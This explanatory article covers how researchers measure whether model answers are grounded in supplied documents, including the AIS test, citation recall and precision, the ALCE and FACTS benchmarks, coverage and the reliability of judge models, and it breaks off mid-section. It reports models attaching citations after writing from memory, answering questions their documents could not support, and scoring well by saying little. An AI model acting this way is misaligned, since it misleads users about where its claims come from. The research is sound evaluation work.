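# Evaluating whether model answers are grounded in supplied sources

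## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in its sources?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Many people now use these models to answer questions from particular documents. For example, a tenant might paste in a lease and ask about the notice period, or a search engine might collect web pages and show a short answer above the links. Each document or passage given to the model is a supplied source. An answer is grounded when the supplied sources support every factual claim in it. A claim is a single statement of fact, small enough to judge by itself.

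Groundedness is only one quality a reader might want in an answer. A grounded answer can miss the point of the question or repeat a mistake in its sources. But a person can usually check groundedness by comparing the answer with the documents, without special knowledge of the subject.

### How a model comes to answer from documents

The simplest way to give a model sources is to paste their text into the prompt, the input the model receives before it writes. When the collection is too large to paste, a search step has to select from it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program uses the question to find a few passages, the system combines them with the question in one prompt, and the model writes an answer from that prompt. In one test in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024), the prompt contained three paragraphs from Wikipedia.

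Chat assistants that search the web work in much the same way, with a search company's index as the collection. Google describes an extra step in its AI answers called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches from the user's query. For example, when a user asks about a lawn full of weeds, the model also searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

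Developers have to add citations to RAG systems, either by having the model insert markers as it writes or by searching for a matching source afterwards. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, of which 126 used outside sources. In about 58% of those 126, the system retrieved the evidence before writing. In 20% it took the evidence from the user's prompt, and in 18% it wrote the answer first and searched for sources later.

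### Why the answer can depart from the documents

An instruction to use only the supplied documents is part of the prompt, and nothing inside the model enforces it. The answer is also shaped by model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without a source. *InterpDetect* (2025) summarises earlier research on how unsupported statements arise. Inside a model, components called attention heads carry information forward from the prompt, while feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training. Unsupported statements often appear when the later feed-forward layers contribute too much and the attention heads give too little weight to the retrieved text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also reviews earlier work, and links such statements to conflicts between memory and evidence and to failures to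 recall knowledge and pass it on inside the model.

Memory does not explain every unsupported sentence. Stolfo compared sentences from several older models with the retrieved passages and with the closest matches in training data. In answers from Pythia 12B, a small open model, that contained at least one correct item, nearly half of the sentences had support in neither place. Stolfo checked only the five nearest training documents for each sentence, so the comparison may have missed some support. But on inspection, many of the unsupported sentences put the right names into statements that were wrong or made no sense.

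### The "according to" test

Evaluators need a definition of support that different readers can apply in the same way. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed one, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023). Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to the passage *P* that the system offers for it if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

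Most sentences in a conversation need some unpacking before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". No source could support or refute those five words alone. What the reader has to judge is their meaning in context: George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this spelled-out meaning an explicature. The full definition has four conditions for a sentence *s* in a context *c*, where *c* includes the earlier conversation and the time of speaking:

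1. The system provides a passage or set of passages *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in *c*.
3. That meaning, written *E(c, s)*, is a declarative statement that makes sense by itself once the time is known.
4. An ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*".

The time matters because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2005 but is true now. The third condition excludes questions and commands from the test.

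Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a two-stage rating task. Raters first see the answer and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and decide whether they can understand all of it. They see the source only if they can, and then decide whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. Hiding the source at first proved crucial, because raters who can see it tend to be forgiving and use it to interpret a vague "he" or "the project" that would puzzle an ordinary reader.

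In the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the whole reply. In one training example, the document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened. The reply "the subway was first opened in 1904" passes, but a reply with "late 1904" fails. Raters must ignore whether the source is correct and whether the reply is useful. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, one model replied with a list of bands, and the reply passed because the list was in the document.

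### What counts as plain implication

Rashkin and colleagues accept some claims that a source doesn't state directly. In one of their examples, the passage gives Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and a release date in November 1968, and the reader subtracts to get his age. They are less sure about the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes when the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions.

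Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that a yes-or-no verdict hides differences in how a source supports an answer. From "The cat sat on the mat", one can quote that the cat sat on the mat, deduce that the cat is able to sit, or add the premise that cats are animals and conclude that an animal sat there. All three usually count as supported. Their other example is a quarterly report from a fictional company, Acme. The report states the revenue, but anyone answering "Is Acme doing well?" must first decide what doing well means.

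Evaluators disagree about how directly a source must support a claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge summaries, instructs judges to accept only what is "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source and to reject doubtful cases. A judge is whoever decides whether a claim is supported, either a person or another model. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), which covers software that builds a memory of its user, also accepts inferences supported by several independent signals. If a user's messages mention boots, trail maps and a weekend in the hills, "enjoys hiking" could well pass under the looser rule and fail under the stricter one. A reported rate of unsupported claims therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the judge followed.

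Rashkin and colleagues leave the exact threshold to whoever uses their test. A reasonable rule is that an answer stops being grounded when the reader has to bring in a separate fact about the world or a personal standard of judgement. Paraphrase, simple arithmetic and the ordinary meanings of words are allowed.

### A worked example: the Velmar Bridge

Two short passages describe an invented bridge. According to passage 1, the Velmar Bridge opened in 1994 and is 310 metres long. According to passage 2, the bridge closed for four months in 2021. A model receives both passages and writes an answer with five claims, four of which have a citation.

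| Claim in the answer | Passage cited | Support in the cited passage? | Support in any supplied source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1994 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It is 310 metres long | 2 | No | Yes, in passage 1 |
| It closed in 2021 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The closure lasted six months | 2 | No, the passage gives four | No |
| It is the region's longest bridge | None | No citation | No |

The answer as a whole is not grounded, because two of its five claims have no support in the supplied sources. How much credit it should get for the other three is a scoring question.

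The table needs two columns of verdicts because the supplied sources can support a claim even when the passage cited for it does not. The sources support the bridge's length of 310 metres, but the figure lacks citation support, which is support in the particular passage cited for it, because passage 2 doesn't mention length. The two unsupported claims also differ. Passage 2 contradicts the six months, so a reader who checks it will catch the error. Neither passage mentions any other bridge, so the sources don't show whether this one is the region's longest.

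### Support, source use and truth

Support is a relation between a claim and a text, regardless of how the model arrived at the claim or whether the claim is correct. Source use is whether the model relied on the cited passage in producing the claim. Truth is whether the claim is correct about the world, whatever the source contains. Researchers often blur these, partly because they have used "faithfulness" to mean both support and source use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the two in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserving "citation faithfulness" for citations where the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

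In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation supports the claim. But almost any model knows this fact from training, so it may have written the answer from memory and then attached a document that happened to agree. The answer looks the same either way, so readers can't tell from it whether the model used the document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that about one in seven citations are attached after the fact in this way on questions based on Wikipedia.

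A model can also draw on a source and still make a claim the source doesn't support. The model that wrote about the Velmar Bridge may well have taken the closure from passage 2 but misstated its duration. The 310-metre figure involves a different kind of error. The answer credits passage 2, but the figure almost certainly came from passage 1, since no model could have learned the length of an invented bridge in training.

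A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. In a 2026 case, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An AIS rater given that page as the source would have to pass the claim.

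True claims that the source doesn't support are common, even in text written by people. In one dataset that Rashkin and colleagues examined, a human-written reference answer says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The supplied passage, which is about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical but not the year, so it doesn't fully support the answer. Rashkin and colleagues also checked a sample of news summaries taken from highlights that journalists had written for their own articles. The articles fully supported only 54% of the summaries that raters could understand, apparently in part because the journalists took some background for granted.

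*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG systems on the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 short factual questions, 18 of which the documents did not answer. The grounded response to those 18 was to decline to answer. Over three rounds, the systems answered anyway in 74 of 162 trials, and 45 of those answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all 45 as successes, although the documents supported none of them. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three products, and 18 questions is a small sample. The questions also concerned public facts, which models often know. With a company's private files, the systems would presumably have known far fewer answers, so answering anyway would have produced more errors.

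For these reasons, some evaluators now give each claim separate verdicts on grounding and correctness. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers about neighbourhoods, records whether a claim could have come from the supplied briefing and whether it is correct. If the briefing lists 79 restaurants and the answer gives another number, the model has misread the briefing. A wrong claim about something the briefing never mentions is a different error. A better-written briefing might fix the first error but leave the second.

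### What an evaluator can know in each test setting

How much an evaluator can establish about grounding depends on where the evidence comes from. With one supplied document, such as an article to summarise, the evaluator can read all the evidence and show either that a claim has support or that it has none. Such a test involves no search step, so it doesn't measure whether a system would have found the right document.

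A closed evidence set is a fixed collection of documents, and an answer may draw on no other evidence. Because the evaluator knows what the documents contain, they can plan questions around them, including questions the documents cannot answer, like the 18 above. The evaluator can also mark in advance which documents an answer ought to cite. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) scores source choice separately from support, because a system can choose the wrong sources and still report their contents accurately. If the documents are synthetic evidence, invented or altered for the test, the evaluator also knows that model memory does not contain their details. However, the test then cannot measure whether answers are true of the real world, where the Velmar Bridge, for example, does not exist.

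On the open web, the evaluator loses most of these advantages. The evaluator can still open a cited page and compare it with the claim, if the page has not changed since the assistant retrieved it. But nobody can read the whole web to show that a claim has no support, and an outsider who sees only the links in an answer does not know what else the search returned. Sources also vary in quality. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored four assistants on support from any source, then on support from credible sources only. The two scores differed for all four because some of the support came from pages of marginal or unverifiable quality.

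## How is a grounding score calculated?

Most grounding scores come from the same four steps. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, compares it with the evidence, and combines the verdicts into a number. Evaluators can do each step differently, and the same answer can get very different scores as a result.

### Splitting the answer into claims

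A program can easily split an answer into sentences, but one sentence often makes several claims. For example, passage 2 supports the year in "The Velmar Bridge closed for six months in 2021" but contradicts the duration. If we score the sentence as a single claim, it fails, and two of the four claims in the Velmar Bridge answer are supported. Splitting it into two claims, one supported and one not, raises the score to three of five.

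Splitting an answer into smaller claims can also inflate its score. For example, "The Velmar Bridge opened in 1994" could be split into the claims that the bridge exists, that it has opened and that it opened in 1994. If the date is correct, the answer would then get credit for three claims instead of one.

A claim that the splitting step misses does not lower the score. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain strategy in Formula One races and scored the explanations with software that recognises only certain types of claim, such as the lap on which a driver stopped for new tyres. One model, asked to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps, wrote that this protected a teammate, Verstappen, and helped Verstappen in a title fight. The supplied data contained neither Verstappen's name nor the title fight, but the software did not recognise these types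 of claim, so the explanation got a perfect score.

### Rewriting the claims and comparing them with the evidence

The evaluator next rewrites "It closed in 2021" as "The Velmar Bridge closed in 2021". Rashkin and colleagues require the meaning to be spelled out in this way before anyone judges whether the source supports it. Careless rewriting creates new errors. If an answer says that the bridge may close again and the rewritten claim leaves out "may", the judge will assess a claim the model never made.

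The judge then compares each claim with the evidence. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, include a small example in their instructions to a judge model. The evidence is that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. The answer has four sentences, which get four different labels:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported |
| Bananas are green. | Contradicted |
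| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support |

The last label affects the score. One claim in three is supported if the evaluator leaves out the friendly closing sentence, but counting that sentence as a pass raises the score to two in four.

To write the usual formula, let *φ*(*E*, *c*) be 1 if the judge finds that evidence *E* supports claim *c*, and 0 if not. For an answer with *n* claims, the support score is:

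support score = (*φ*(*E*, *c*₁) + *φ*(*E*, *c*₂) + … + *φ*(*E*, *c*ₙ)) / *n*

Here *E* is everything in the supplied sources. Many researchers call this score "precision" or "faithfulness". Citation scores use a similar sum, but *E* contains only the passages that the answer cites for the claim being checked.

### Five scores for one answer

The two Velmar Bridge passages contain four facts: the year the bridge opened, its length, its closure in 2021 and how long the closure lasted (four months). If all four are relevant to the user's question, five common measures give the following results.

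| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Support score | Claims that any supplied source supports ÷ all claims | 3/5 |
| Citation recall | Claims that their own citations support ÷ all claims | 2/5 |
| Citation precision | Citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations | 2/4 |
| Response score | 1 if the sources support every claim, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | Relevant source facts that the answer conveys ÷ all relevant source facts | 3/4 |

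The support score and citation recall differ because the answer cites the wrong passage for the bridge's length. The uncited claim about the longest bridge lowers citation recall but not citation precision, which counts only the citations the answer includes. Coverage is the highest of the five scores here because it measures how much of the passages' content the answer conveys. The answer gets only the duration wrong, and its invented claim about the longest bridge doesn't lower the score.

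A small repair to the answer can change some scores without changing others. Citing passage 1 for the length would raise citation recall to 3/5 and citation precision to 3/4 but leave the other three scores unchanged. Deleting the claim about the longest bridge would raise the support score to 3/4, but the response score would still be 0 because the answer would still include the claim that the closure lasts six months.

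An evaluator scoring many answers also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose one answer makes a single supported claim and another makes ten claims, five of them supported. The answers score 100% and 50%, so their average is 75%. Pooling the claims instead gives six supported out of eleven, or 55%. Pooling gives more weight to long answers, and these often have more room for mistakes.

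### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

The standard formulas for the two citation scores come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, ALCE, has three sets of 1,000 questions. For each question, a system must search a large collection of 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web, write an answer, and cite up to three passages per sentence. The judge is a language model trained to decide whether one text entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first should accept the second.

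ALCE normally treats each sentence as one unit. For a sentence *s* with a set of cited passages *C*, the rules are:

1. The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and all the passages in *C*, joined together, support *s*. Otherwise it is 0.
2. A cited passage *p* is irrelevant if *p* alone does not support *s* and the other passages in *C* support *s* without it.
3. The citation precision of *p* is 1 if the citation recall of *s* is 1 and *p* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

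An answer's citation recall is the average of its sentences' scores, and its citation precision is the average of its citations' scores. The passages cited for a sentence are joined because the sentence may draw on several of them. If a sentence gives a person's years of birth and death, and each year comes from a different passage, neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, but both citations get full scores.

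Scoring by sentence instead of by claim would change the Velmar Bridge scores. Suppose the model wrote its five claims as three sentences. The first gives the opening year and the length, and cites passages 1 and 2. The second says that the bridge closed for six months in 2021 and cites passage 2. The third says that it is the region's longest bridge and cites nothing. The first sentence passes because passage 1 contains both facts, but its citation of passage 2 counts as irrelevant. The other two sentences fail. Citation recall and citation precision are both 1/3, compared with 2/5 and 2/4 when the same content is scored by claim.

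The rules can penalize citations that give only partial support. If one passage supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it, the second counts as irrelevant, even if a reader would find it useful. Human raters who scored the same citations for Gao and colleagues gave credit for partial support, and their precision scores were usually slightly higher than the automatic ones.

The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored a group of models with ALCE's formula and with a modified version. With ALCE's formula, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a citation precision of 39.5%, 22 points behind the small open model Llama 2 7B. With the modified formula, it had 72.3% and was two points ahead. Its citation recall hardly changed. Citation precision scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

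Some papers combine the two scores. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't make up for very poor recall with excellent precision. For the Velmar Bridge answer, scored by claim, the citation F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

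The models that Gao and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their results show what affects the scores. When ChatGPT was given five retrieved passages, its citation recall was 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions from the forum site Reddit. In another test on the factual questions, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These responses contained almost as many of the expected short answers as those written with the passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. Much of what the model wrote from memory was correct, but the attached passages seldom supported whole sentences.

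### FACTS Grounding and the all-or-nothing score

Partial credit can be misleading when one wrong detail could do harm. If a summary of a patient's notes contains nineteen correct claims and one invented allergy, its support score is 95%, but the invented allergy could still harm the patient. The response score avoids this problem by failing the whole answer if any claim is unsupported.

FACTS Grounding is the best-known benchmark with an all-or-nothing score. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it with 1,719 prompts. Jacovi and colleagues published 860 and kept 859 private so that outsiders could not tune their models to the whole set. Each prompt has an instruction, a document and a request. The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. They average about 2,500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The longest has 32,000 tokens, or roughly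 24,000 English words.

The instructions tell the model to use only the document. In one prompt, the document explains how US courts have interpreted a budget provision on medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" In other prompts, the user requests a summary or a rewrite of the document. The prompt writers avoided tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A high score is therefore evidence of careful reading and reporting, but little evidence of skill at long chains of inference.

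The current version, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe, works as follows:

1. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately check each answer against the prompt. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it.
2. The same two models check whether the answer deals with the user's request. An evasive answer counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word of it.
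3. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the two.

The second step checks for answers that are grounded but useless. For example, a user might ask for the main reasons revenue fell and be told, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." In the first version of the benchmark, an answer failed this check only if all three judges rejected it. The check lowered the models' scores by a few points at most, but that was enough to swap the top two. It removes the most evasive answers but doesn't measure how much of the relevant material an answer contains.

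An all-or-nothing score depends heavily on answer length. Suppose each claim in an answer has probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims passes with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per claim, an answer with five claims passes about 90% of the time, and one with twenty passes about 67% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, so the exact figures will differ. Still, when a model scores 70%, the share of its claims that lack support is probably far smaller than 30%.

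These are some of the grounding scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost twenty points below GPT-5. The totals don't show why, because a model could lose points by inventing more claims, by writing longer answers with the same error rate, or by evading more requests.

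The table is now out of date, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists many later models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card the company updated in October 2026. Later reports can also be less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) card gives the model an overall FACTS score of 40.6%, the average of its scores on the grounding test and three other tests of factual accuracy, so readers can't work out the grounding score from it. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announcement says that Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, keeps the private prompts and the public leaderboard.

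### Why the two versions of FACTS are not comparable

The best score on the first leaderboard, in December 2024, was 83.6%. A year later the best score was 74.2%. The two scores come from different measurements, so the lower one is not evidence that models became worse at staying within a document.

The second version keeps the same prompts but replaces the original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two newer models. It also revises their instructions, which makes at least GPT-5 a stricter judge. Results from the first version show that the choice of judge can change a score considerably. Before the check for evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 75.1% of the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to the private prompts, while GPT-4o passed 51.3% of them. For the other models, the most lenient and the strictest judge differed by at least nine percentage points.

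The two published tables have no model in common, so they don't allow even a rough conversion between the two versions' scores. The nine-point fall could reflect stricter judging, worse answers or both, so scores are comparable only within one version.

### How saying little raises the score

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making very few claims. Suppose it had written only "The Velmar Bridge opened in 1994" and cited passage 1. The support score, citation recall, citation precision and response score would all be perfect, but coverage would be 1/4.

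Gao and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut on ALCE. They used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, since a passage supports its own sentences. The problem showed up only in the separate correctness score, because the two sentences left out much of what the questions asked for.

Coverage is harder to measure than support because the evaluator needs a list of everything a good answer should contain, and most questions have no such list. For the Reddit questions in ALCE, Gao and colleagues had a model write three claims per question and checked how many each answer conveyed, which is only a rough substitute. Santillana chose Formula One because a program can use its timing data to list all the checkable facts behind a decision. For a driver's tyre strategy, these are the number of stops, the lap of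 each stop, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position.

The resulting benchmark has 7,253 cases from 157 races, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana compared six leading models on a sample of 207 cases and combined the support score and coverage into an F1 score. The paper's summary highlights a result for Portuguese alone, where the most precise model, grok-4.3, had a support score of 0.89 but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last by F1. The same model came first by F1 in English.

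| Model and language | Support score | Coverage | F1 | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 6th of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 1st of 6 |
| grok-4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 1st of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 2nd of 6 |

Last place in Portuguese was also close, since five of the six models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.65. A content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the English cases for grok-4.3 and one other model, so the English comparison is not quite even. In all three languages, though, the model with the highest support score did not have the highest F1. Santillana found a milder form of the same disagreement with weather forecasts, where each record contains only a few facts, so a model has less to leave out.

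When Santillana asked five of the models, in English, to state every fact the data could support, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Two models improved, but grok-4.3 dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that weak prompting does not explain low coverage. But such a large drop is odd after a request for more detail, and a scoring error may have contributed. In earlier runs, the scoring software silently counted failed calls to the model that extracts claims as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers.

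The case for measuring coverage follows from the formula for the support score, so it doesn't depend on these results. Whether to merge support and coverage into one number is less clear. The original Velmar Bridge answer, with its two unsupported claims, has a support score of 0.6 and coverage of 0.75, which give an F1 of 0.67. The one-sentence answer has an F1 of only 0.4. Someone who wants an overview of the bridge might agree with that ranking, but someone who will act on the answer without checking it would probably prefer one reliable sentence. Reporting support and coverage separately lets readers decide which matters more to them.

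### Scoring the exact passage

A citation to a whole document may support a claim but help the reader little. A tenant who asks about a notice period and is referred to a forty-page lease still has to search it for the relevant clause. Some evaluators therefore require the model to quote the words that support each claim, and they score both the quotation and the choice of document.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required two small open models to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word snippet from it. They separately scored the cited documents against those that annotators had marked as correct, and the snippets against the marked evidence. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 58.1% for documents but only 6.2% for snippets. Gemma-3-12B had an F1 of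 36.6% for documents and 28.8% for snippets.

Part of the problem was that the models often misquoted the source by a few words. Yeginbergen and colleagues tried replacing each such quotation with the closest matching text in the cited document, provided the two were similar enough. On a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's snippet score from 12.8% to 61.9%. On BioASQ, the score rose only to 24.2%, which suggests that the model was also choosing the wrong evidence there. The order of the documents also seems to have mattered, since 81.8% of the BioASQ citations pointed to the first two of the five supplied.

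A model can get a low snippet score even when the text it quotes supports the claim. For example, if a document states a fact twice and the annotator marked only the first place, a model that quotes the second may lose points. So Yeginbergen and colleagues also asked people and a judge model whether the snippets supported the claims. Support scores were generally high, even where the snippets matched the marked evidence poorly.

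### Scoring steps of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. A score for the final answer ignores these steps, although users may rely on them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) checks whether each step is grounded. A step passes if the supplied documents support every claim it introduces, or if those claims follow from the documents by valid deduction.

From the Velmar Bridge passages, a model could reason that the bridge opened in 1994 and closed in 2021, so it was about 27 years old when it closed. That step is valid, even though neither passage gives an age. An invalid step would be to reason that the bridge has never closed at any other time because the passages mention only one closure. Pham and colleagues call this kind of error an overreaching claim. They also count a step as an error if it says information is missing when the documents contain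 it. "The passages don't give the bridge's length" would fail if one of them does, even though the sentence adds no new fact about the bridge.

GRACE tests whether the documents support the written reasoning steps, not whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. Pham and colleagues collected reasoning from ten models on four sets of questions. Two sets required the models to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two came from logical reasoning exams. Human annotators then labelled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning. Of the pieces with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer. The annotators worked on cases where three judge models had disagreed, so the benchmark contains more difficult cases than ordinary use would. The share of faulty steps ranged from 29% to 49% across the four sets, but these figures are not estimates of how often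 models reason badly in general.

Pham and colleagues also used these step scores to train models. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for correct final answers improved its answers, but the share of its steps that a judge model accepted fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for grounded steps raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers slightly more. In a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct answers did not lower that share.

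## How reliable are the judges that decide what is supported?

All of these scores depend on a judge's verdicts, and judges make mistakes. Researchers validate a judge by running it on claims or answers that people have already labelled and counting the disagreements.

### Comparing a judge with human labels

A judge can reject a claim that the source supports or accept one that it doesn't. Two rates describe how well it avoids these errors:

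- Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts.
- Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects.

Papers about detecting "hallucinations" often swap the two names, because they treat an unsupported claim as the thing to detect.

For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had labelled as grounded or not. They published only percentages, which imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not. (The paper prints the ratio as 79:19, probably a slip for 79:21.) The table gives the implied counts for the two judges they chose, the three judges from the first version and, for comparison, an imaginary judge that accepts every answer.

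| Judge | Grounded answers accepted, of 252 | Ungrounded answers rejected, of 68 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new instructions | 183 (72.6%) | 46 (67.6%) | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 210 (83.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, old instructions | 223 (88.5%) | 20 (29.4%) | 75.9% | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old instructions | 198 (78.6%) | 19 (27.9%) | 67.8% | 53.2% |
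| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 249 (98.8%) | 10 (14.7%) | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Accepts everything | 252 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 78.8% | 44.1% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human labels, is a poor guide here because most of the answers are grounded. A judge that accepted every answer would have higher accuracy than both of the chosen judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy in the table, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

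Macro-F1 gives the rarer label equal weight. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "grounded" and one for "ungrounded". For each label:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (2 × correct uses of the label + all the judge's errors)

GPT-5 made 91 errors, rejecting 69 grounded answers and accepting 22 ungrounded ones. Its F1 score is 80.1% (366/457) for "grounded" and 50.3% (92/183) for "ungrounded", an average of 65.2%.

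The two chosen judges have almost the same macro-F1, but GPT-5 missed about a third of the ungrounded answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed just over half. Both did much better than the old judges, which missed between 71% and 85%.

The counts also help explain why scores fell between the two versions of the benchmark. On these same 320 answers, the three old judges would have given an average score of 86%, and the two new ones 70%. That 16-point drop is larger than the nine-point fall in the best published score, so stricter judging could account for all of that fall.

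### Four kinds of automatic judge

The oldest automatic judges still in use are entailment classifiers like the one in ALCE, which decide whether one text follows from another. Small trained checkers, of which MiniCheck is the best known, do the same job but learn from examples closer to the real task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck as a general language model further trained on 14,000 entailment examples and 21,000 examples written by a much larger model.

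A third option is to give a large general-purpose model written instructions and ask it for a verdict, as FACTS does. In 2026 several companies also released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. They are very cheap to run because they don't write any text.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck with 12 prompted models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. After they corrected the benchmarks' labels, MiniCheck reached a macro-F1 of 81.2%, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 86.0% and OpenAI's o1 at 85.4%. MiniCheck trailed the best model most on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved all but one of the prompted models.

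LLM-AggreFact, the main public ranking of judges, tests them on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50%. In mid-November 2026 the top five systems were all decision models, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines three models, which Hobbs and Hinson sell. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 78.5% to 80.5%, which covers all of the top five scores, so the leading systems are effectively tied. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, they all score only about 60%.

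### Equal scores, different mistakes

A tie in balanced accuracy can hide large differences in what a judge lets through. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, ran six models on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people had marked the unsupported content. Three of the models were within 0.2 points of one another:

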